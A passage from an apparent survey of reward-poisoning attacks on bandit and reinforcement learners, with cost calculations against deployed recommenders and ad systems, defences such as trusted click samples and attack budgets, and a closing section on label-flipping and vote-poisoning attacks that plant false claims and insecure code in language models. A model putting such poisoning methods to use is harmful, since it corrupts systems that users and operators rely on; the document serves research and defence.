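The second attack adds at most f fake records per arm at a time and pauses between batches, because a thousand one-star ratings in an hour would attract attention. Each batch is meant to keep the arm suppressed until the next one arrives. The total number of fake records and the proven bounds are the same as in the one-time attack.

However, the proof has a gap when batches are small. The formula for the pause squares the difference between the target's cautious estimate and the arm's average, so it gives a long pause even if the arm still looks better than the target. For example, adding ten zeros to 346 records averaging 0.8 lowers the average only to 0.78. If the target averages 0.5, UCB will choose the arm again immediately. The guarantee holds only if the first batch is big enough to push the arm below the target by itself. In the experiments, the attack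 held back any batch whose result it couldn't certify.

The attack's calculation also sets the length of the pause, which is the longest gap the attack can tolerate. The theorem would not cover a site that forced longer gaps between suspicious ratings.

### Which learners the attack covers

Zeng and colleagues extend the one-time attack to learners they call suppression-bounded. If an arm's average stays below the highest average for the rest of the run, such a learner will, with high probability, pull that arm at most B more times. UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy are all suppression-bounded.

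The attacker adds enough bad records to outweigh the true rewards the arm already has and the B that may still come. If U is a cautious upper estimate of the arm's mean and L a cautious lower estimate of the target's, the number needed is just over

(U − L)/(L − r_min) · (N + B),

where N counts only true records. The attack is cheap if N + B is o(T). For epsilon-greedy, B is roughly the number of times the learner will explore the arm at random. With ten arms and an exploration rate that falls as 10/t, that is a few dozen in a million rounds. With a fixed rate of 10%, it is more than 10,000 and grows in proportion to T, so the attacker's cost does too.

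This leads to a weakness that attackers who rewrite rewards don't have. If true feedback on an arm also arrives by another route, such as from readers who find an article through a search engine, the attacker must outweigh those records too, as Zeng and colleagues point out. If their number grows in proportion to T, the attack may no longer be possible at o(T) cost. Zuo's learners get similar protection by continuing to show arms that look bad, but they lose reward by doing so, whereas the learner loses no reward when readers arrive by themselves.

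### Results in simulation

The main experiment used ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with each rating converted to 0 or 1. The attacker promoted the least popular of the ten. After a million rounds, counting both true and fake records, UCB had selected the target an average of 99.68% of the time over 20 runs, under both the one-time and the periodic attack. The attacker waits for 346 records on each of the nine other films, or about 3,100 in total, which accounts for nearly all of the remaining 0.32%.

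For comparison, Zeng and colleagues added the same number of fake records with the same rewards at random times. UCB then selected the target only 0.02% of the time. A fake record has the most effect when an arm has little true data. By the middle of the run, the best film has hundreds of thousands of true ratings, so a few hundred or a few thousand fake ones hardly move its average.

The attacks on Thompson sampling reached 99.99% with an average of 17.65 fake records, but this result doesn't apply to bounded ratings. The nine competitors, whose means ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, received about two fake records each. The attack starts when an arm has 14 records. If those average 0.7, adding two zeros lowers the average to 0.61, well above the target's 0.45. The fake rewards must therefore have been far below zero, which is impossible for clicks or star ratings.

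### Learners that start from a log

Many systems begin by learning from a log of past interactions, which is called a warm start. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who adds fake records to that log before the learner begins and can do nothing afterwards. The attacker sees the true log and knows the learner's policy, the horizon and the range of rewards. The size of the attack is the number of fake records, whatever rewards they contain, which is closer to what a buyer of fake reviews pays for. The attack succeeds against UCB if, with high probability, UCB picks the attacker's target in every round after the warm start.

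An attacker who only lowers the competitors' averages faces the same problem as before. A competitor's average can't go below the lowest possible reward, so its exploration bonus must be no larger than Δ, the gap between that reward and the target's mean. This takes about 9σ² ln T/Δ² records per competitor. The totals for ten arms, a million rounds and σ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Target's mean above the lowest reward, Δ | Bad records needed on the nine competitors |
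|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,100 |
| 0.2 | 7,000 |
| 0.05 | 112,000 |
| 0.016 | 1,090,000 |

In the last row, the attacker needs more records than there are rounds. The alternative is to add good ratings for the target. Real rewards will gradually dilute these, so keeping the target's average raised by ρ over T rounds takes about ρT fake records on a scale from 0 to 1. But every competitor then needs fewer bad ones. For a target with a mean near 0, the total is

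ρT + (K − 1) · 9σ² ln T/ρ².

In the example, the best value of ρ is about 0.08. The attacker adds about 82,000 good records to the target and spreads about 41,000 bad ones over the nine competitors.

The two-to-one split follows from how promotion and suppression depend on ρ. Raising ρ by 1% increases the number of fake records needed for promotion by 1% and reduces the number needed for suppression by about 2%. At the best ρ, the number of records added equals the number saved, so promotion must use twice as many records as suppression. The same holds for the attack on Thompson sampling. Against epsilon-greedy, the saving is only 1%, so the attack by Zeng and colleagues divides the records equally.

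They prove that the cost against UCB is of order K log T when the target's mean is well above the lowest reward and of order

T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3)

when it is close to it. Matching lower bounds show that no attack of this kind on UCB can do better in either case. Near the boundary even the constants match, and any attack with close to the minimum cost must spend about two thirds of its records on the target. An attacker who accepts a few lost rounds still has to spend a fixed share there. A seller who buys five-star reviews for a little-liked product is therefore using the efficient method.

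The lower rate is hard to reach because the attacker has to be sure that the target's mean is high. The attack estimates this mean from the true log and subtracts 2β. With five true records per arm, 2β is about 2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the attacker must always assume that the mean is 0. A target that averages 0.5 needs about 130 true records before the reduced estimate rises above 0.

The number of fake records needed near the boundary is also hard to call small. In the example, the attacker adds about 124,000 records for a million rounds, or about an eighth of the number of rounds. At 100 million rounds, the share falls to about 3%. The theorems also assume that the log contains few real records. With five real records for each of ten arms, the learner must accept all 124,000 fake records alongside only 50 real ones.

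### The warm-start experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on MovieLens-25M, which has 25 million ratings. They counted ratings of 4 or more as 1 and the rest as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had 11 positive ratings out of 669, or 1.6%. The competitors were the most frequently rated of the other films. Each film started with five true records.

After the start, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round of every run, for every horizon and number of films tested. As the horizon grew, the cost approached the predicted minimum and the target's share approached two thirds.

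They compared this with an attacker who works during the run and overwrites every reward from a competitor with zero. This attack defeats every learner with log T regret, but with ten films and a million rounds, UCB still chose the other films in nearly half of the rounds. As the table above shows, when the target's mean is 1.6%, it takes about a million bad records to make UCB give up on the competitors, and an attacker who only overwrites competitors' rewards can't reduce that number. The theorem still holds, but the attack needs far more than a million rounds to have much effect. For a target this unpopular, adding fake praise works better than erasing competitors' rewards.

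The attack by Xu and colleagues, which corrupts only the first rounds, has a similar problem, and its cost is undefined when the target arm's mean reward is exactly zero.

Thompson sampling also chose the target in every round after the start. The attack needed less tampering than overwriting rewards with zeros, except with the fewest arms. For epsilon-greedy, Zeng and colleagues used artificial rewards and let the attacker write the whole log. Every non-random choice went to the target. The number of fake records needed is of order √(TK log T) when the exploration rate falls as 1/t. With ten arms (K) and a million rounds (T), their formula gives about 31,000 records, a quarter of the number for UCB.

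### Learners that escape

These attacks apply to UCB, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and other learners with a known limit on how often they pull an arm that looks bad, but not to every no-regret learner. Exp3, for example, divides each observed loss by the probability with which it chose the arm, and a fake record about an arm it didn't choose has no such probability.

The attacker also needs to know more than in ACE or the overwriting attack, which require no knowledge of the algorithm. The warm-start attacker calculates the number of fake records from the learner's policy. A rough idea of the algorithm may be enough for the general attack on a running system, because extra fake records don't weaken the attack. An attacker who isn't sure which of the three standard algorithms is in use can therefore plan for the largest plausible B, though this means adding more records.

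The two-worlds argument doesn't settle whether a bandit algorithm can be immune to attackers who can only add fake records, because it needs attacked data that look exactly like honest data. In an ordinary bandit problem, every record results from a choice the learner made. A guarantee for that problem doesn't restrict how the learner handles any other records, so the learner can discard them.

A learner given a log for a warm start can be immune to attacks on the log by ignoring it, and can still be a no-regret learner. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, note that ordinary UCB started from scratch keeps its log T regret whatever the log contains. However, it has to repeat exploration that an honest log would have made unnecessary.

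They also prove that a learner can't have both advantages without further information. Suppose arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2 in the log. In one environment this is true, and in another arm 2 is slightly better once the learner starts. The logs look the same in both. To do substantially better than UCB when the log is accurate, the learner has to pull arm 2 less often than UCB would, so it collects too little data to notice when the log is misleading. Its regret in the second environment is then larger than order √T, even if the log is infinitely long. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a similar result for a learner whose only task is to find the best arm.

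A known limit on the log's error changes this, much as a known attack budget does. If at most 500 of an article's 10,000 logged clicks and non-clicks are fake, they can shift its average by at most 0.05. MIN-UCB, Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, takes such a limit as an input for each arm. It computes one index from new data alone and a second from all the data, adds an allowance for the possible error to the second, and uses the lower. With no limit on the error, it becomes ordinary UCB. Their proof treats the logged rewards for each arm as independent draws from one distribution, so deliberately planted records would need a separate proof.

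A learner that is already running can protect itself by accepting feedback only on its own recommendations. The attacker then has to send fake visitors and rate whatever the site shows them, like the bots in the advertising example. Each visit corrupts one round by at most 1, and the attacker can't choose which arm it affects. C is therefore at most the number of fake visits. BARBAR's guarantee applies here, so o(T) fake visits cause only o(T) regret.

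## What the result means for recommendation and advertising systems

The path a click takes from the reader's screen to the learner determines whether a site faces an attacker who can rewrite rewards or one who can only send fake visitors. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe that path step by step in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. They built the Decision Service, a bandit system at Microsoft that chose the news on the MSN homepage for tens of millions of users. Its settings are ten years old, but clicks go through similar stages in newer systems.

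### The path of a click

1. A reader opens the homepage. The system looks up the context, such as the reader's location and past clicks, and picks an article. It logs the context, the article and the probability of that choice under an event ID.
2. If the reader clicks, the browser sends the site a message with that ID.
3. A join service matches the click to the display. On MSN it waited ten minutes, and if no click had arrived by then, the reward was 0.
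4. The learner updates its model from the joined records.
5. Every five minutes, the web servers receive a new model.

The join service waits the full ten minutes even if a click arrives at once, because articles that draw quick clicks would otherwise look better than they are. But the rule also lets an intruder effectively erase a click by delaying it ten minutes, even without permission to edit anything.

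| Who | What they can change | Which results apply |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder or insider at the join, or between the join and the learner | Any reward, after seeing the choice | The attacker of Jun and colleagues; no no-regret learner is immune |
| Click-fraud operator | The responses of their own fake visitors | The corrupting adversary, with cost counted in visits; BARBAR limits the loss |
| Seller with fake accounts, where users may rate any item | Extra records for any item | The fake-data attacks of Zeng and colleagues; UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy are vulnerable |
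| Insider who can edit reader profiles | The context | Attacks on contexts |
| Insider who can replace the model | The recommendations themselves | None needed |

The seller moves up a row if the site accepts feedback only on its own recommendations. The Decision Service comes close to this, because a click message must carry the event ID of a real display. A fake reader who can't guess other readers' event IDs can respond only to what the site showed them.

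Two recent papers describe the same join. *Request-Only Optimization for Recommendation Systems* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that groups a user's reactions to all the items in one request, typically four to seven, before passing them on for training. The reactions to one request arrive within 16 minutes of each other on average. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that joins user actions with their context and updates the live model every ten minutes. Neither paper presents its system as a bandit, but a bandit fed by such a pipeline would be exposed at the join.

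### Bandits in use in 2025 and 2026

Spotify deployed a contextual bandit, which uses information about the user, on its Home page in March 2025. It chooses the mix of music and podcasts for each user (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025, *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*). The reward is 1 if the user plays anything from the page. A neural network learns from two weeks of logged data, and in 1.5% of cases the system explores by trying a mix close to the user's past habits.

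Roblox, a gaming platform, uses Thompson sampling to choose the thumbnail that advertises each game. According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, feedback takes three to seven hours to reach the learner, which uses only the last seven days of data. Updates in such systems often come two to eight hours apart. The reward is 1 only if the user starts the game and plays for longer than a set time.

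*Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2025) studies a third system, which sells advertising in an Android app store in Asia with more than 40 million monthly users. When someone searches for a keyword, advertisers compete for one sponsored position. Thompson sampling draws an estimate of each app's installation rate. The store multiplies each estimate by the advertiser's bid and gives the position to the app with the highest result. The winning advertiser pays only if the user installs the app.

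*From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) reports a neural version of Thompson sampling in production. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a bandit for push notifications, where the real goal is a purchase, booking or subscription that may come much later. The learner therefore trains on a faster substitute signal, which helps an attacker because a quick reaction usually costs less to fake than a purchase.

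Who would want to attack a bandit system depends on what its arms are. Spotify's bandit chooses the balance of music and podcasts, so someone selling fake plays of a song gains little from manipulating it. On Roblox, the arms are thumbnails for the same game, so the obvious attacker is a rival who wants the game to display its worst thumbnail. In the app store, the arms are competing businesses, so a likely attacker is much closer to the one in the theorems.

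Because the app store charges for each installation, an advertiser who fakes installations of its own app has to pay for them, while a rival pays nothing to have bots search for the keyword and ignore the winning ad, as in the earlier click-fraud example. With the store's starting values, an ad with 9 installations from 1,434 displays has an estimated installation rate of about 0.69%. Another 1,434 displays to bots that install nothing would halve it to 0.35%.

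### Learners that keep exploring or forget

Some of these systems are not strictly no-regret learners. Spotify explores at a fixed rate, and Roblox's learner discards data after a week, so it has to keep retesting thumbnails it had already found to be worse. MSN explored at a fixed rate of 33% and reset its learning rate every day to give new data more weight.

False rewards therefore expire, and an attacker has to keep supplying new ones. The total tampering then grows in proportion to T, so the attack no longer meets the definition of success. But the practical protection is modest. Suppose the news site has a million visitors a week, articles with click rates of 5% and 3%, and a UCB learner. An attacker who erases every click on the better article would erase about 1,900 clicks in a year if UCB used its full history, and about 58,000 if it used only the past week's data. The larger number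 is 30 times the smaller but still only one click for every 900 visitors, and the site would lose about a million clicks.

Operators of neural systems can conclude little from the theorems about whether their systems are vulnerable or safe. Feijer and colleagues prove no regret bound for Spotify's bandit, so an argument that starts from such a bound doesn't apply to it. But the bandit still learns from the results of its own choices, and it collects little further data on an option that looks bad.

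### Fake feedback as a business

There is good evidence that people fake feedback for money. Zeng and colleagues cite research on Amazon by He and co-authors (2022; not the team behind weighted regression), who observed sellers recruiting reviewers through private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the purchase in return for a five-star review and sometimes added a commission. Allowing only buyers to leave reviews doesn't stop this, because the reviewers do buy the product.

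The best-known figures on false activity come from advertising, but they are old. According to PPC Land's *invalid traffic*, a trade-press history, the Association of National Advertisers and the security company White Ops examined 5.5 billion ad displays from 181 campaigns in 2014. They projected that bots would cost advertisers $6.3 billion worldwide in 2015. YouTube acknowledged in April 2026 that channels accumulate false activity through services that sell views and subscribers, but did not say how much of the activity on the platform is false.

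Platforms filter this traffic. Microsoft Advertising's *General and sophisticated invalid traffic filtration methodology* covers all clicks on its own and its partners' sites, but says the filter is unlikely to find every invalid click. Google reports that new tools based on language models cut invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad placements by 40%. That figure covers only one kind of invalid traffic, and we can't tell how much remains without the starting level. Google's *Description of Methodology* says Google's accreditation covers the counting of clicks and invalid clicks. This is useful to advertisers, but it doesn't show how many false clicks get through.

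These accounts describe false reviews, views and clicks, but none documents an attack on a bandit learner or traces the false data to a change in what a bandit showed. The successful attacks by Jun and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues were in simulations, some of which used public film ratings.

Much advertising fraud aims to collect payment for fake clicks, not to change which ad the learner prefers. A website owner who sends bots to click on ads on their own site wants to be paid for the clicks and doesn't care which ad wins. If bots make up a tenth of visitors and click on everything, ads with true click rates of 5% and 3% appear to have rates of 14.5% and 12.7%, so the better ad still looks better. Large fraud losses therefore don't imply that anyone is steering the learner, and a small, targeted fraud could steer it while adding little to total losses.

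Click filters also miss some manipulation that affects a bandit. A bot that loads an ad without clicking leaves no click to inspect, and an intruder who erases real clicks leaves fewer records. Even when a filter catches a false click, the learner may already have used it. Roblox's delay of several hours leaves time to remove bad records before an update, while MSN's ten-minute delay left much less.

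### False information about the visitor

A contextual bandit can also make bad choices because someone has falsified its data about the visitor. Garcelon and colleagues studied attacks on contexts as well as rewards in linear bandits. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) extends the idea to learners that use neural networks.

The attacker in this study can see the true context and the learner's choice, but not the rewards or the learner's code. From past choices, the attacker builds a model that imitates the learner, then uses it to find small changes to the context that are likely to make the learner choose the wrong arm. The method also accounts for how suspicious each change looks and saves its limited number of attacks for promising rounds. In tests on three datasets, including Yelp and MovieLens, it caused 2.8 times as much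 regret as earlier attacks. The tests did not include a live service.

For context poisoning, Telikani and Gandomi prove a lower bound on the damage that grows in proportion to the number of attacked rounds. In the two-worlds argument for reward poisoning, by contrast, the attacker acts in fewer than 1% of rounds and the learner makes the wrong choice in nearly all the others. Context poisoning also has to happen before the learner chooses, and Telikani and Gandomi consider it the hardest kind of attack to carry out. Still, checking every click isn't enough to protect a site if someone can edit the reader profiles.

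### Couldn't such an attacker just change the page?

Zeng and colleagues doubt that an attacker could realistically rewrite every reward, since nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real restaurant customers. They are right that outsiders can't do this. Someone who did have that access might seem to have no need for poisoning, and an administrator who can replace the model doesn't need it.

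But someone with access to the click stream doesn't necessarily have access to the recommendations. MSN built its own join service, which several parts of the site shared, but separate components trained and stored the models, so a person who maintained the join service might not have been able to change the models. The attacker also needs to alter far fewer rewards than the objection suggests, about 2,000 clicks per million visitors in the earlier news-site example.

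Poisoning is also harder to trace than a swapped model. The Decision Service keeps enough information to rerun its training exactly, so if someone had replaced a model by hand, a rerun would produce a different one and reveal the change. But a rerun would produce the same bad model again if someone had falsified the rewards before they reached the log.

### Campaigns that end early

The theorems describe what happens as T grows, but real campaigns can be short. In Rashid and colleagues' data, the median keyword had 1,434 ad displays and 9 installations in a week. A bound of order log T is not very informative for a problem of that size because the constants matter more than the logarithm.

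The objection is sound for UCB. In the usual example of two articles and 1,434 visitors, UCB with the standard formula would show the better article to about 57% of visitors without an attack. If an attacker erased every click on that article, UCB would still show it to about 40%, because its exploration bonuses are much larger than the difference in click rates. The attacker would erase about 28 clicks to make the site lose 5 clicks.

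Thompson sampling, which Roblox and the app store use, reacts much faster. Suppose it starts with no information and shows each article 100 times, and the worse article gets 3 clicks while the better one gets 5. If the attacker erases all 5, Thompson sampling has only about a 6% chance of picking the better article next. So a short campaign can be very easy to attack, and it may end before enough true data arrive to correct the mistake.

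Batched updates force the attacker to erase more clicks. Zhao and colleagues simulate batches of 10,000 displays. If the first batch is split evenly between the two articles, the attacker has to erase about 250 clicks instead of 5, because the learner doesn't react to early results until the batch ends. The drawback is that the site shows bad options for longer when nobody is attacking.

### Defences that follow from the attacks

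A site can limit how much each account contributes to the training data. If each account may contribute at most 5 ratings between 0 and 1, then 200 fake accounts can change the total by at most 1,000. This lets a fraud team estimate the otherwise abstract budget C. The limit has to apply to the records used for training. *Sona Technical Report* describes a cap of 1,000 recent events per user, but it is meant to save storage and processing, and it applies to the user's profile, not to the number of training records the user creates.

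The arithmetic behind such a limit is simple, but none of the work on deployed systems tests one against an attack. The limit would do nothing against an intruder who alters other people's clicks, and it would be weak against sellers who pay many real customers for one review each.

A better starting estimate can also limit the effect of early fake records. Roblox used to discard all its data on a game's thumbnails whenever a developer added a new one, and restarted with an assumed success rate of 50% that carried the weight of only two observations. Under the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced, a new thumbnail's starting estimate carries a tenth of the weight of the best thumbnail's data. If that weight equals 10,000 displays and the starting estimate is 1%, then 100 fake successes raise the estimate to 2%. Under the old method, they would have raised it from 50% to 99%. Zhao and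 colleagues designed their method to waste fewer displays rather than to stop fraud, and they did not test it against attacks. In their live test, the share of displays going to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 50.6%.

Checking the data against a trusted sample is the defence with the firmest theoretical support, because Rangi and colleagues proved that a number of checks of order log T can restore normal regret. For instance, a site could record a random sample of clicks on a separate server that the attacker can't reach and compare them with the joined data.

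Another possible check is to compare the bandit with a fixed alternative in a separate experiment. Spotify describes this practice in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, where it treats a contextual bandit as a product feature. If the bandit does worse than the fixed alternative, something has gone wrong. But this helps against poisoning only if the experiment gets its results from a different source, because the same altered clicks would distort both the bandit and the experiment.

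The Decision Service's safeguards are also vulnerable to false clicks. They use logged data to estimate how well another rule for choosing articles would have performed. The estimate divides each click by the probability of showing that article, as Exp3 does with losses. With 20 articles and MSN's exploration rate of 33%, an article that the learner doesn't favour appears with a probability of 1.65%, so one click on it counts as about 61. Ten false clicks among 10,000 visits would raise the estimated click rate of a rule that always shows the article by six percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues suggest using these estimates to withdraw bad models automatically, but false clicks might lead the system to keep a bad model or withdraw a good one.

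The two-worlds attack doesn't change the favoured arm's rewards, so an auditor should focus mostly on the other arms, which are rarely shown. In the example where the attacker erases 2,000 clicks on the better article, that article gets about 50,000 of the site's million displays. Checking 1,000 random displays from the whole site would find about 2 erased clicks, while checking 1,000 random displays of that article would find about 40.

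This also requires a second, trustworthy record of each click, since an erased click looks the same as a reader's lack of interest. The advice follows directly from how the attack works, but no field trial has tested it. Its emphasis needs to change when fraudsters promote an item with fake praise, because the false records may then be about the item the site shows most.

A learner such as SE-WR needs an assumed attack budget, C, which a site can choose by considering what fraud costs and what it earns. Suppose that promoting an article is worth $5,000 to a fraudster and each convincing fake visit costs $20. A fraudster who wants to make a profit can afford at most 250 visits. Each visit changes a reward by at most 1, so the site can set C to 250.

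On the news site with click rates of 5% and 3%, this allowance raises the regret without an attack from about 3,600 clicks per million visitors to 4,600. If 250 fake visits arrive at the start, a learner without the allowance could drop the better article permanently and lose nearly 20,000 clicks, while a learner with it would have a regret of only about 5,000. The allowance therefore lowers expected regret if the chance of such an attack is above roughly 6%. The fraudster would need at least 750 fake visits, costing $15,000, to make a learner with the allowance drop the better article.

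The guarantee behind this calculation is proven by a theorem, but the dollar figures are the site's own guess. Fraud gets cheaper when someone finds a way around the filters, and a political group may spend more than any commercial return would justify. An intruder inside the pipeline can alter one more click at almost no cost. A budget based on the price of fake visits doesn't protect against that intruder, so the site has to control access to the click stream and keep a record of clicks that the intruder can't reach.

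## How far the result extends to other systems that learn from feedback

The argument against no-regret bandits rests on four premises. Two are that the learner knows the world only through its rewards and that it has low regret, and reinforcement learners often meet both. The other two are that the attacker can disguise false rewards and needs to alter rewards only when the learner departs from the target, and these can fail in reinforcement learning. Language models that learn from people's ratings have no such regret guarantee, so the evidence that an attacker can poison them comes mostly from experiments.

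### When choices have later consequences

In reinforcement learning, each choice also affects the situation, or state, that the learner faces next. The learner looks for a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every state. It adds up its rewards over an episode, such as one visit to a site.

Suppose the news site chooses only the lead article, and some readers then go on to a second page, where half of them click on something.

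| Lead article | Click rate | Readers who go on | Total clicks per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better article | 5% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Target | 3% | 10% | 0.08 |

Even if an attacker erases every click on the better lead article, the article still earns 0.20 clicks per visitor because its readers go on to the second page. The attack that defeats every bandit learner with log T regret therefore fails here.

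The attacker could also erase the second-page clicks of readers who came from the better article. This works if the learner records only a total for each visit, because the problem is then an ordinary bandit. But many reinforcement learners keep a single estimate for the second page, regardless of which article led there, and readers of the target article keep adding true clicks to it. If we ignore exploration, such a learner ends up showing each article to half of the visitors. The attacker has to erase about 125,000 clicks per million visitors for as long as the site runs, so the total number of erased clicks grows in proportion to T. Shared states protect this learner much as shared weights protect some linear bandits.

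If rewards can take any value, the attacker can get around this by charging the better article in advance for the clicks it will bring later. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for the smallest change that is sure to work. When the learner takes a non-target action a in state s, the attacker subtracts

max( Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ, 0 ).

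Here Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking a once and following the target policy afterwards, V(s) is the total from following it throughout, and ε is a margin. The last term divides ε by μ, which measures how often the learner would be in that state. A mistake in a rare state loses the learner little reward, so the attacker has to make the mistake look worse. In the example, Q − V is 0.25 − 0.08 = 0.17. Subtracting that from a click rate of 5% gives −12%, which is impossible because a click rate can't be negative.

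In the U2 attack, the attacker starts out knowing neither the environment nor the learner's algorithm. The attack requires many learners that face the same task one after another, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a new user. The attacker replaces the early learners' rewards with coin flips, which makes all actions look equally good. A learner able to notice a slightly better action has to keep trying them all, so the attacker can observe what each action earns and where it leads. The attacker then subtracts a cautious version of the formula from the remaining learners' rewards.

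The number of learners used up in this way grows only as the logarithm of the total, so the average attack cost per step falls towards zero as both the number of learners and T grow. This result is weaker than a successful attack on one bandit learner, because on a site that runs a single learner, the attacker might still be giving coin-flip feedback when the horizon ends. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, which is rarely true of large problems.

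*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under mild conditions, an attacker who adjusts the false rewards to the learner's progress can impose a policy in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states. If the false rewards ignore the learner's progress, the number is exponential. The paper also proves that no attack works if each change to a reward has to stay below a certain size.

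Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are some target policies that an attacker cannot impose by changing only the rewards of non-target actions. An attacker who can also change the learner's actions can impose any policy. When the learner picks the better article in the example, this attacker shows the reader the target article instead and erases any click on it. The better article appears to earn 0.05 clicks per visitor, all from the second page, against 0.08 for the target. If the learner's regret is at most 1,000 clicks per million visitors, it picks the better article at most about 33,000 times, and the attacker erases only about 1,000 lead-article clicks.

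This attack uses total corruption of order √T against any learner whose regret is of order √T. No attack can succeed against all such learners with corruption of a lower order, because one robust algorithm has regret of order √T + C², where C is the total corruption. PE-WR's bound has the same form.

The strongest recent result is the condition by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, which an attacker who knows the environment can use to check whether a target policy can be reached. Their attack for an unknown environment first steers the learner to the target policy, then uses the true rewards it observes to calculate lasting penalties for other actions, and switches to those penalties. The total tampering is of order T^(3/4), the same exponent as for the linear bandit attack on LinUCB. But the bound also contains the factor d^(3/2) · H^(5/2), where d is the number of features and H the number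 of steps per episode. With ten of each, that factor is 10,000, which makes the bound too large to be useful for a run of a million episodes. The attack also requires a learner that builds a model of the environment and is optimistic about what it hasn't tried. If the attacker's calculation finds no suitable penalties, a different attack might still succeed, so that failure doesn't prove the system is safe.

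### Changing the action instead of the reward

An attacker who can swap the learner's actions may not need false rewards. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, study this attack on UCB in an ordinary bandit. Suppose three articles have click rates of 5%, 3% and 1%, and the attacker wants the site to show the one with 3%. Whenever UCB picks another article, the attacker shows the reader the worst one instead. UCB credits the resulting clicks to the article it picked, so the other two articles both appear to have a click rate of 1%.

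The attacker doesn't need to know the click rates. It keeps its own averages and swaps in the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound (the average minus a margin for error), which is soon nearly always the worst arm. UCB then picks the target in all but order log T rounds, and the attacker makes order log T swaps. The attack can't promote the worst arm, because the attacker has no worse arm to swap in. Liu and Lai prove that no action-swapping attack with order log T swaps can make UCB pull the worst arm in all but order log T rounds.

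Every click in this attack is genuine, so a second server could detect the attack only if it recorded which article the reader actually saw as well as the clicks. Liu and Lai's defence is a version of UCB that uses wider confidence intervals and assumes a known limit A on the number of swaps. Its regret is of order log T or A, whichever is larger.

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) extends the method to reinforcement learning. The amount of manipulation needed is again logarithmic against UCB-H, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds exploration bonuses as UCB does, even when the attacker doesn't know the environment.

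### Language models that learn from ratings

Companies adjust language models to people's preferences after their main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

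The theorem about bandits doesn't directly apply to a model that trains once on a fixed set of comparisons. Such a model doesn't choose its data as a bandit does, so false labels can't stop it from receiving the true ones. But the theorem can still apply to a system that updates in batches. If a system retrains every week on ratings of its own latest answers, those answers determine what data it collects, so the theorem applies if the system has a no-regret guarantee.

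RLHF and DPO also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, write the result of training as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an attacker wants to promote an answer with an old probability of 1%. If the attacker manages to give that answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, its probability rises to only 7% when τ is 0.5. When τ is 0.1, it rises to over 99%. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage, but it equally limits what the model can learn from honest ratings. A bandit with a fixed penalty of this kind would not be a no-regret learner, because it could never switch fully to a good arm.

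Kusaka and colleagues ask how few labels an attacker has to flip to produce a given reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training then depends on the labels only through the sum of each label times the difference between the two answers' features. If one comparison has twice the feature difference of another in the same direction, flipping its label changes the sum twice as much. The attacker can therefore start from any set of flips and search for a smaller one with the same effect, which is a standard optimisation problem. This reduces the number of flips most when there are many more comparisons than features. The theory assumes the attacker can set the probability of each label exactly, whereas a real attacker can only flip whole labels and would need to see the entire data set.

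DPO has a similar weakness. Each comparison pulls the model's parameters in a certain direction during training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that, for a simple class of models, flipping a label changes that pull by a fixed amount, whatever the current parameters. The original label pulls towards one answer with strength σ(−z), and the flipped label pulls towards the other with strength σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z is the model's current preference. The size of the change is the sum of these strengths, which is always 1, so it does not depend on z. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of each flip before training and combine those that move the model towards the goal. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the same property to design versions of DPO that resist such flips.

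### One user's votes

Both attacks on labels assume access to the training set. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who can only chat with the model and rate its answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer on heads and a false one on tails, then upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. One false claim was that a "wag", an invented animal, lives in Africa.

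They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on mixtures of such votes and ordinary feedback using KTO, a method that uses single ratings instead of comparisons. Before the attack, the model chose the false claim about made-up animals in 5% of multiple-choice questions and the false financial news in 34%.

| Content of the false votes | Share of the training data | Test | False or insecure answers afterwards |
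|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up animals | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 51% to 65% |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Multiple choice | 81% |
| False financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean records | Multiple choice | 73% |
| Insecure program code | 200 of 2,000 | Writing code | 60% |

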